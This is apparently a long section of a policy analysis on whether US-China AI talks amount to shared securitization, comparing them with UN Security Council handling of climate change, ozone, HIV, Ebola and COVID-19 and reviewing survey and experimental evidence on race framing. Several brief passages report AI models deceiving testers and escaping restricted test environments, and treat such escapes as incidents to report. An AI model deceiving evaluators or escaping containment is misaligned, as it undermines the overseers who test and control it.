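### Are they protecting the same thing?

Even the shared vocabulary has more than one meaning. In Washington, Xi spoke of guarding together against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which is a danger from people. In Shenzhen, he spoke of a risk that Xinhua translated as one of "safety" and EconoTimes as one of "security", presumably both translating *anquan*. Bessent's notification plan concerned national security, which each government defines for itself.

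Each side also sees the other's AI as a threat. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September, China's minister of state security had made a similar complaint about American models.

The interests of the United States and China still partly overlap. Neither government gains if terrorists use AI to make a weapon, if one country mistakes the other's runaway software for an attack, or if a machine starts a war that nobody ordered. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens has good reason to prevent all three. Because each is protecting its own state from some of the same events, the two can cooperate to a limited extent. This falls short of macrosecuritization, in which they would put the survival of humanity ahead of their rivalry.

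### Shared threat or summit language

The idea of a common danger has arguably returned. Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but his treasury secretary had just proposed a formal channel with China. The two governments resumed talks after a gap of more than two years, while still divided over trade, Taiwan and chips. Roytburg found that the American administration's private diplomacy was more cooperative than its public statements, the opposite of what one would expect if the talks were only for show.

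On a sceptical reading, the leaders needed something pleasant to announce. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged, and American officials tightened the chip rules days before Shenzhen. In July, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but find it hard to act together because they have also said AI is valuable for global competition.

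The sceptical reading explains more of what the governments have done so far. Rivals can want an incident channel without changing their view of each other, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. But new chip controls don't prove that the talks are empty, since the superpowers also negotiated arms limits while they competed. A measure that required a government to give something up would help distinguish the two readings.

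A first test is whether the governments count failures at their own laboratories as incidents. If an American model escaped from a test and Washington told Beijing before Chinese officials found out, the warning would be hard to dismiss as summit language. If each side used the channel only to complain about the other's hackers, that would support the sceptics.

Regular meetings would be a more modest sign. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Such talks can still be fragile. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022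 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. If an AI dialogue kept meeting through a similar quarrel, that would suggest that both governments found it useful in itself.

The military understanding can be tested soonest, because Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could publish one sentence in English and Chinese stating whether humans must take part in every military decision made with AI or only in major operations. Compliance would be much harder to check, since outsiders cannot tell from the targeting software whether a person approves each shot.

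## What happened when climate change and pandemics were treated as security threats

US-China talks on AI are too recent to have produced much. Governments have dealt for longer with climate change and infectious disease, two other dangers that cross borders and do not come from an enemy. Since 2000, diplomats have brought both to the UN Security Council, with very different results.

### Climate change at the Security Council

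In April 2007, Britain used its month as president of the UN Security Council to call the Council's first debate on climate change. It did the same for AI sixteen years later. Margaret Beckett, the foreign secretary, told the meeting that the issue was "our collective security in a fragile and increasingly interdependent world", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). She described climate change as a threat to everyone but did not ask for exceptional measures. She said Britain wanted a shared understanding of the problem and did not intend to pre-empt other UN bodies.

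Pacific island states gave her the strongest support. Speaking for them, Papua New Guinea's delegate said that climate change threatened small islands no less than guns and bombs threatened large nations. He wanted the Council to keep the subject under continuous review and to consider what happens to a country's sovereignty when its land disappears.

China's delegate said that the UN Security Council had no professional competence on climate change and too few members to reach widely acceptable decisions. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the work of UN bodies in which every state has a seat. In the climate negotiations, poorer countries could insist that rich ones, which had produced most of the past emissions, should cut first and pay more. They had much less influence in the Council, where five powers hold a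 veto. Brazil's delegate made a similar argument about AI in 2023.

Germany tried again in July 2011 to have the Security Council address climate change. Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked the Council to formally recognize climate change as a threat to international peace and to appoint a special representative. The members settled for a statement that climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats", and asked the secretary-general to include relevant climate information in his reports on conflicts (the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications* (2011)).

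Over the next decade the Council mentioned the effects of warming in resolutions on particular places, including several African countries and Iraq, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed the first resolution on climate and security in general. It would have asked the secretary-general to make climate-related risk a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict, but would not have required anyone to cut emissions.

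The draft had the support of 113 of the UN's 193 members. Neither Russia nor China had announced how it would vote, according to Security Council Report (2022), and there was considerable suspense in the chamber on 13 December. Twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected that the draft Security Council resolution on climate-related security risk made a "generic, automatic connection between climate change and international security", VOA reported. India's ambassador said that the draft's supporters were trying to evade their responsibilities in the climate negotiations, and that developed countries owed $1 trillion in climate finance. China's Zhang Jun, who spoke about AI in the same chamber in 2023, warned against the "securitization of climate issues". Even Kenya,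 which voted in favour, declined to co-sponsor a text that lacked broad agreement (the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk into Conflict-Prevention*).

Russia sells oil and gas, so it had other reasons to keep climate change off the agenda. India's complaint is harder to dismiss, because rich countries had promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and missed the target.

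### Why no emergency measure fitted

The main cooperation on climate took place outside the Council. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992, and in 1997 added the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for developed countries. By its second period the protocol covered only about 15 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions (von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann 2013, *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change*). Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every government sets its own target and reports on its progress, but the targets are not binding. Forecasts of warming have since fallen, partly because solar panels and batteries became cheap. Global emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025.

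Corry's distinction between threats and risks helps explain why this cooperation took the form of targets and reports. Emergency powers work best against a direct cause of harm, such as a ship that a navy can stop. Greenhouse gases come from heating, farming, transport and industry in every country, and no decree can quickly replace all of these. Officials have to change the conditions that produce the emissions, which takes decades of investment and ordinary lawmaking.

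Von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann add that the remedy depends on what those warning about climate change want to protect. If it is a state, officials worry about refugees and wars over water, and they prepare their armed forces. If it is vulnerable people, governments pay for dams or help families move. Only those who want to protect the whole planet call for something like a moratorium on emissions, which would address the cause, but that demand is the least likely to succeed. Describing climate change as a risk rather than a threat allows more time for prevention, but it raises the question of whose losses are tolerable, since the worst effects reach poor countries first.

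They therefore suggest that security talk may have "prevented rather than furthered" deep cuts in emissions by directing attention to conflicts that warming might cause. That is possible, but they cannot know what governments would have done without such talk, and the cost of replacing fossil fuels seems enough to explain most of the delay. They also credit security arguments with getting climate change onto the agenda and winning it new supporters. Oels disputes earlier research that found these arguments had a negligible effect on policy, arguing that international climate policy did change.

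The 2021 veto had limited effects too. Krampe and de Coning, two researchers on climate and conflict, expected it to delay the Council's formal recognition of climate security by a year or two, but not to stop the UN's work on it from growing.

### The ozone layer

Governments dealt much more successfully with ozone depletion than with climate change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

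Governments later turned the Montreal Protocol's cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, and every UN member has joined the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s. At the Security Council's 2007 debate on climate change, Slovakia's foreign minister cited the protocol as proof that governments can quickly reverse a global problem once they agree on targets.

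The Montreal Protocol's targets were unusually easy to agree on. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had resisted regulation for years but accepted international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Many makers of spray cans had already switched to other gases after an American ban in 1978, and most customers hardly noticed. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy.

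The harm was also measurable, since instruments on the ground and on satellites could track the ozone and doctors could estimate the additional skin cancers. But the delegates signed the treaty before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The treaty gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and richer ones later set up a fund to help them. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so they had little to gain from refusing to join.

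Nathan Sears judged that attempts to securitize the ozone hole as a threat to humanity had at least partly succeeded. That is doubtful under the Copenhagen School's definition of securitization. Scientists and diplomats warned of a danger to everyone, but governments responded with a timetable, trade rules and money, which are all part of normal politics. The resulting agreement, one of the most successful on a global danger, therefore needed very little securitization.

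Uchaev and Kvartalnov attribute the failure on climate to officials treating such threats as permanent. The ozone agreement also complicates this explanation, because many of the same governments were phasing out CFCs during the climate debates the two researchers studied, from 1987 to 1992. This does not refute the explanation, since most warnings about ozone concerned cancer and crops, but the difference in cost is a simpler explanation.

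### HIV/AIDS

In January 2000 the Security Council held its first meeting on a health problem, AIDS in Africa. The American ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, argued that UN peacekeepers might be spreading the virus. That July, the UN Security Council (2000) warned in resolution 1308 that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council asked for better training of peacekeepers and encouraged states to offer their own troops voluntary, confidential testing. These cautious measures did not directly help civilians, who made up most of the infected.

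*The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* (Feldbaum, Lee and Patel, 2006) found mixed evidence for the claim that HIV/AIDS was a security threat. In 1998 the UN's AIDS programme had estimated that soldiers had two to five times as many sexually transmitted diseases as civilians. Later estimates put the HIV rate among soldiers at about the civilian rate or slightly above it. There was no evidence that HIV had started or prevented a war. The argument about peacekeepers had better support. According to unpublished figures, the share of Nigerian troops in Sierra Leone with HIV rose from 7 to 15 per cent over three years of duty.

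Feldbaum and his co-authors nevertheless concluded that the link to security had brought more political commitment and money. In 2003 President George W. Bush announced a five-year, $15 billion programme. But the price of the drugs had fallen steeply in 2001, and churches and patients' groups had campaigned for treatment, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was due to fears for national security.

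In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe accepted that security language could raise awareness and resources, but warned that it could also move the response from civil society to armed forces and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. A state acting from national interest might treat its soldiers and elites first. And if officials describe an illness as an overwhelming threat, they make it harder for people who have it to lead ordinary lives.

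Some of the feared harms of treating HIV as a security threat had already occurred. Russia had excluded people with HIV from military service since 2003, and in 2001 Eritrea had demanded that the UN send it no infected peacekeepers, though the Security Council refused. Feldbaum and colleagues add that armies often classify their infection figures, which makes prevention harder to plan. They also suggest that strategists might welcome an epidemic in a hostile army. Resolution 1308 avoided the worst of these dangers by recommending confidential tests. Elbe thought securitization theory could not settle whether the gains were worth the risks, but that people who knew about the risks could reduce them.

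### Ebola

The Council went much further over Ebola. By September 2014 cases in West Africa were doubling every three weeks, and the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had asked the UN for help. On 18 September the members unanimously adopted a resolution declaring the outbreak "a threat to international peace and security". A record 130 countries co-sponsored it. The secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, set up a UN emergency health mission and said the response had to grow about twentyfold (the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014)).

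Of these cases, this one comes closest to a successful macrosecuritization. The Council declared a threat, and its audience, most of the world's governments, accepted the claim. The measures were unusual but consisted mostly of aid, such as field hospitals, laboratories and an airlift. Members also asked states to reopen their borders, because isolation was keeping doctors and supplies out.

Elbe's worries were partly justified. In August, Liberian soldiers had sealed off a poor district of the capital and opened fire during protests, and a teenage boy died. The Liberian government welcomed the troops that the United States later sent to build treatment centres. Frightened governments also ignored the request about borders. Australia had voted for the resolution but stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries in October.

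The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people before it ended in 2016. Health workers, safer burials and changes in behaviour did much to stop it, and the outbreak in Liberia had begun to slow before many of the foreign treatment centres opened. The resolution may have brought help sooner, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the alarm already spreading in rich countries.

### COVID-19

After the far larger COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, António Guterres, by then the UN secretary-general, appealed on 23 March for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people. The UN Security Council took until 1 July to support him in resolution 2532, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO). The Council demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a 90-day humanitarian pause,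 but few armed groups complied.

Governments had meanwhile acted alone. Most closed their borders or restricted entry, and more than 80 countries and territories limited exports of medical goods such as masks. Closing the border worked for some countries. New Zealand, for example, kept the virus almost entirely out until most of its people had received a vaccine. But restrictions could also penalize countries for reporting new variants. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries stopped flights from the region within days, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. This gave governments a reason not to report the next dangerous variant they found.

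Vaccines followed a similar pattern. By mid-November 2020, rich countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved just over half of the doses ordered in advance. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, had planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half of that. India, COVAX's most important supplier, suspended exports that spring when its own hospitals were overwhelmed.

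Treating the Covid-19 pandemic as a national emergency helped produce vaccines quickly. Fearing for their own countries, the American government and others paid companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Several vaccines were in use within a year of the virus's discovery, though people in poor countries waited longer for protection.

Negotiators later tried to correct this. In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement under Article 19 of the WHO constitution, which allows them to make treaties. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The agreement's central bargain is that countries quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous germs and in return receive fair access to the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would reserve 20 per cent of their production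 for WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Governments stated that WHO would gain no power to order lockdowns or travel bans.

They left the details of this exchange to an annex, which WHO (2026) said was due in May 2026. On 1 May, WHO announced that the negotiators needed more time, and the World Health Assembly agreed later that month, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Under the 2025 terms, states can sign the agreement only after adopting the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

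### The comparison with AI

| Feature | Ozone layer | Climate change | Pandemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors who must act | A few chemical makers and their governments | Nearly every country and industry | Every country, starting where the outbreak begins | A few companies, mainly in two countries, but more as costs fall |
| Speed of harm | Decades | Decades to centuries | Weeks to months | Unknown, possibly very fast |
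| Visible warning events | Antarctic hole | Heatwaves, floods and fires | Patients and deaths | Models escaping from tests, but no catastrophe |
| Clear remedy | Substitutes for CFCs | Known, but slow and expensive | Isolation, treatment and vaccines | No proven way to control systems far more capable than people |
| Military advantage from defection | None | Small | Small, apart from biological weapons | Possibly decisive |

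The regulation of CFCs to protect the ozone layer is the most encouraging comparison for AI. A few companies build the most capable AI models, as a few companies once made most CFCs, and a small number of governments could regulate nearly all of them. But DuPont could stop making CFCs and still sell refrigerants, while an AI company that stops building more capable models has no substitute of equal value to sell. A country that secretly kept building such models might also gain power over others, which is a stronger incentive than the cheaper refrigerators a country gained by continuing to use CFCs.

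That last difference also limits the comparison with pandemics. Most governments benefit when their neighbours have vaccines, since healthy neighbours are less likely to infect them. Hoarding vaccines was therefore often short-sighted, even for a country that cared only about itself. But a government that shares its best AI with a rival may be arming it, so keeping the technology at home can be rational.

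After southern African scientists openly reported the Omicron variant, other countries suspended flights from the region. Fear of similar penalties could discourage reporting through the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. If the United States told China about an escaped model and China responded with sanctions or public accusations, American officials would be slower to report the next one.

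Climate change resembles AI in that the dangerous activity is also a source of wealth, and people disagree about who should pay for restraint. But governments could spend thirty years improving climate agreements because each tonne of carbon adds only a little to the damage. If AI systems began to improve their successors rapidly, negotiators might have only months. If progress slowed, they could build up an agreement gradually, as climate negotiators did after Kyoto.

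The evidence of danger is harder to interpret for AI than for the other threats. Scientists had measured the ozone hole, and Ebola patients were waiting outside clinics when the Security Council voted. Researchers have seen AI models deceive testers and escape from restricted environments, but they cannot tell from these incidents how likely a catastrophe is. A much more serious event might persuade governments of the danger, but it might also come too late to serve as a warning.

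Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect than illegal production of a banned gas, because progress inside an AI laboratory leaves no trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that countries had agreed to stop making, were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

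## Does treating AI as a security matter help or harm cooperation?

Diplomats and scholars disagree about whether treating AI as a security matter helps cooperation. Some argue that security language gets the attention of busy heads of government and pushes them to agree, as happened in the UN Security Council over Ebola. Others argue that it turns a shared problem into a contest. Xiao warns that talk of an "AI race" pushes the United States and China towards mistrust just when they most need to cooperate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* adds that race reasoning weakens support for international coordination, and that China has warned against any framework that might contain its AI progress.

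### What would count as evidence

If security language helps cooperation, governments that adopt it should then promise more than before and keep more of their promises. Grave warnings followed by vague declarations would count against this claim. So would strong agreements reached with little talk of emergency, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

If security language harms cooperation, we would expect contacts between rivals to shrink after officials adopt it. We would also expect governments to share fewer test results and resist inspection, and voters to become less willing to accept limits. The claim would be doubtful if rivals kept making agreements they could verify while describing each other as threats.

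People who say that treating AI as a security matter helps cooperation often have a danger to humanity in mind, while people who say it harms cooperation are usually thinking of a danger from another state, so both claims could be true. A fair test has to record what speakers want to protect when they call AI a security matter.

No study has isolated the effect of security language on AI agreements between governments. Researchers have instead surveyed the public, run a laboratory game and assessed which projects rivals could safely share. Each approach tests only part of the argument.

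### Agreements and refusals from 2023 to 2026

| Event | Dominant frame | Who joined | What they promised | What they carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council debate, July 2023 | Threat to peace, disputed by Russia and Brazil | The Council's 15 members | Nothing | No decision |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Shared risk | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Joint study of risks, separate national policies | A scientific report and further summits |
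| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Shared risk, handled among partners | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, without China | Cooperation on testing models before release | Joint British and American tests |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Specific risks for the US, the wider relationship for China | US and China | Nothing in public | The channel lapsed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk management | 16 companies | Safety frameworks with thresholds | Several published frameworks |
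| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear danger | US and China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Unknown, with no means of checking |
| Paris, February 2025 | Opportunity | 58 countries, including China, but not the US or Britain | Wider access, study of jobs and energy | A platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Opportunity and development | Many countries, including the US, Britain and China | Trustworthy AI, with nothing binding | Little that anyone could check |
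| Washington, September 2026 | Rivalry with some shared risk | US and China | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Dialogue reported in November, no public sign of the channel in use |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Rivalry with some shared risk | US and China | By the American account, guardrails and humans in military decisions | No published text |

The last two rows rest on thin evidence. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Udinmwen found that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

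Whether summit hosts present AI as a danger or an opportunity predicts little by itself about how states will cooperate. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi both emphasised opportunity, yet the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one. Agreements with many signatories tended to contain weak commitments whether the hosts talked about danger or growth. The closest practical cooperation, joint testing, took place between Britain and the United States, which already trusted each other.

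The promise made in Lima gives the first claim some support. The most specific restraint on AI that Washington and Beijing have both published concerns nuclear weapons, which governments have treated as a security matter for eighty years. But neither country had announced a plan to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike, so the promise required them to give up little.

The table can't show what caused any of these results. In January 2025 a new American president took office and DeepSeek released R1, and the Paris summit followed within weeks. Comparing 2023 with 2025 therefore can't separate the effect of different language from the effects of different governments and models. In 2026 talk of a common danger returned, but by then models were far more capable and both leaders wanted to extend a trade truce. Classifying the frames also takes judgement, and the table leaves out any talks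 that governments kept secret.

A better study would compare how the same two governments negotiate over several subjects in the same months. If American and Chinese officials described AI-made weapons as a common danger and chips as a contest, researchers could see whether talks on weapons moved faster than talks on chips. The subjects would still differ in more than the language officials used, so something else might explain any difference in speed.

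### When protecting one country protects others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national security measures can either help or harm cooperation. They borrow a distinction from Buzan and Wæver, in which a link between national and global security is positive when states share a definition of the threat and negative when they see each other as the threat.

Suppose the American government requires developers to stop their models from giving detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Officials do this to protect Americans, but the model also refuses a would-be attacker in Jakarta. If this prevents an epidemic, it protects China too, and China loses nothing from the American rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states share a motive here, since each wants to keep its monopoly on the use of force.

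The measure also gives the United States a selfish reason to cooperate. If four of five equally useful models refuse to help an attacker, the attacker will use the fifth, so American officials should want Chinese developers to add similar safeguards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that national action could lead to wider agreement, and note that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national reasons before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison is limited because safeguards against terrorists do not restrain a government's own laboratories, and the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after the convention was negotiated.

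If Washington required AI companies to guard their model weights against Chinese spies, China would lose an opportunity to copy them. But better protection would also keep out criminals and terrorists, and leave fewer copies of a dangerous model in circulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore count it as a measure motivated by rivalry that may still benefit everyone. The benefit shrinks if another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and Chinese developers often publish theirs.

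The effect on cooperation also depends on how the government protects the weights. It can encrypt them and tighten access to servers without disturbing cooperation, but classifying safety findings or banning joint research with Chinese scientists would cut off contacts through which both countries learn about shared dangers. The time gained by preventing theft could be used to proceed more cautiously or to race further ahead.

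One way to sort such measures is by whether a government would mind if its rival copied them. The United States should welcome Chinese safeguards against biological weapons. It would have mixed feelings about China securing its model weights, which would keep out American spies as well as terrorists. It would be alarmed by a Chinese drive for military superiority through AI, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think could even provoke an attack on data centres.

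All of these are national securitization, so that label alone is not enough to predict whether a measure will help cooperation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends less on who is to be protected than on how officials describe the threat and what they do about it. The examples make this conclusion persuasive, but it is based on reasoning about likely effects, and nobody has measured the results.

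### What race messages do to public opinion

The closest thing to a direct test is an American survey experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in January 2019, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told every participant that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short articles. One urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

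Participants then rated two policies, investing more in military AI even if it worsened the race, and cooperating with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. The nationalist article and the one about common humanity had little effect. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation.

That single effect could be due to chance, because testing three articles on two policies makes six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant result at the usual 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of race talk by itself, because even people who read no article had just heard that a race was beginning.

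People who supported one policy were hardly less likely to support the other (the correlation was −0.05). *AI on the Battlefield*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found something similar for lethal autonomous weapons. People who learned that other countries were already developing such weapons became more willing to build them, but their support for global limits did not change.

Survey answers outside experiments suggest that the kind of fear matters for cooperation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI. On a ten-point scale, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. Even so, more than half of those who chose a specific arrangement preferred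 a multinational or public-private partnership, though the most common single answer was "none of the above".

With age, income and sex held constant, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about 14 per cent higher for each extra point of concern about China, but this concern had no clear link with choosing a multinational partnership. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 23 per cent higher for each extra point of belief that AI needs monitoring. This matches the difference between the national and humanity frames, although it doesn't show that either attitude caused the choice.

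Fear of AI does not reliably produce restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk were the least effective at mobilizing them, while those about jobs and children were the most effective.

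Public support for international AI rules is also weakest in China and the United States, where it would matter most. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Americans also differ by party, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats saying it is important for their country to lead in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026).

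Even if voters would accept an agreement, governments have to negotiate it, and they can ignore public opinion. No survey shows how Trump, Xi or their advisers respond to warnings about AI.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed repeated choices by 338 participants, paired to compete against each other. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

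Contrary to the study's prediction, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Further exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest model. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

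This suggests how mistrust could be dangerous. If American officials believe that China is cutting corners or pulling ahead, they may cut corners too, and Chinese officials may do the same. But the researchers found this pattern only after their original predictions failed, so it needs a new test. They also did not vary the language, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. An AI catastrophe could hurt both sides, which might make real competitors more careful or more eager to develop the technology first.

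### Which safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, asked whether joint work on technical AI safety would advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They judged two areas less difficult than the others.

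One area for cooperation is verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system. For example, engineers from both countries could develop a method to confirm how much computing power a training run used without revealing the model. One side might hide a flaw in the method that would let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

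The other area is shared protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which would fill an obvious gap in the channel that Trump and Xi announced. Sharing computing infrastructure is harder because a rival could use it to build more capable models. Joint evaluations are also harder because techniques for finding the limits of a model's abilities can help improve it. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" raised performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

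These are expert judgements about technical exposure. None of the 22 experts worked at a Chinese institution, and they didn't test whether officials in either country would agree. Their historical cases do show that rivals sometimes share safety technology for selfish reasons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans.

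Nuclear arms control is the best evidence against the claim that security thinking always destroys cooperation. Few subjects have been more securitized, yet the first START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let each side keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, still has no inspections, and the United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance partly to protect companies' proprietary information. But even strong verification depends on the wider relationship between the parties. Russia halted inspections under a later treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

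American and Chinese scientists have kept working together while their governments quarrelled. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes research links that survived a collapse in cooperation on policy. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China became the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that place. However, they exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data are incomplete, so their figures provide almost no evidence about the effect of the October 2022 chip controls.

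### Would the chip controls pass Rita Floyd's test?

In *The Morality of Security* (2019), the security scholar Rita Floyd asks when officials are right to use exceptional measures. She adapts just war theory, which sets conditions for starting, fighting and ending a war. In short, she requires a real threat to survival, something worth protecting, and a sincere intention to protect it. The expected good must outweigh the harm, and securitization must have a better chance of success than milder alternatives. Officials must then address the threat with as little harm as possible, respect basic rights, and end the exceptional measures when the threat has passed.

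Unlike the Copenhagen School, Floyd holds that securitization is justified only if the threat is real. American controls on selling advanced chips to China have difficulty meeting this requirement. An AI system that let China disarm the United States would threaten the country's survival, but experts disagree about whether such a system is possible. The export law sets a much lower standard, treating American technological leadership as a security need in itself, although the country could lose its lead without facing destruction.

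On Floyd's account, a political order is a legitimate object of protection if it meets basic human needs, and the United States does. The officials' sincerity about the export controls is less certain, because they gave military reasons in 2022 but allowed some of the sales in January 2026 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Proportionality is the hardest condition to judge. The controls probably slow Chinese military AI, but they also deny chips to hospitals and universities and give Beijing a grievance to raise in every negotiation. A fair calculation must include the agreements the two countries might otherwise have reached, which nobody can count. Milder alternatives, such as restricting only sales to military users, are easier to evade because civilian buyers can pass chips on to the military.

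The controls most clearly fail Floyd's criteria on when such measures should end, because officials have set no condition under which China could buy freely again, and a policy of preserving a lead has no natural end point. By those criteria, it would be easier to defend a narrower rule that covered computing power for identified weapons programmes, with regular reviews and stated grounds for lifting it. Someone who thinks a decisive Chinese advantage is likely would judge the present controls more favourably, but would still need to say when the controls should end.

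### Do interests decide, with language following?

Governments' choice of words may matter little if they first decide what serves their power or wealth and then describe the danger to suit. Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, an essay by a scholar at Tsinghua University, comes close to this view. It suggests that American warnings about frontier models make Silicon Valley's companies look indispensable, that Europe's emphasis on ethics suits its strength in regulation, and that China challenges Western control of the rules by calling AI safety a global public good.

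Events support much of this. The United States restricted chips seven months before the industry's leaders issued their warning about extinction. Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip in December 2025 even though his government was still describing AI as a race for dominance. The AI channel agreed in Washington came out of a summit that also dealt with tariffs and American coal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That looks more like ordinary bargaining than a response to a threat to survival.

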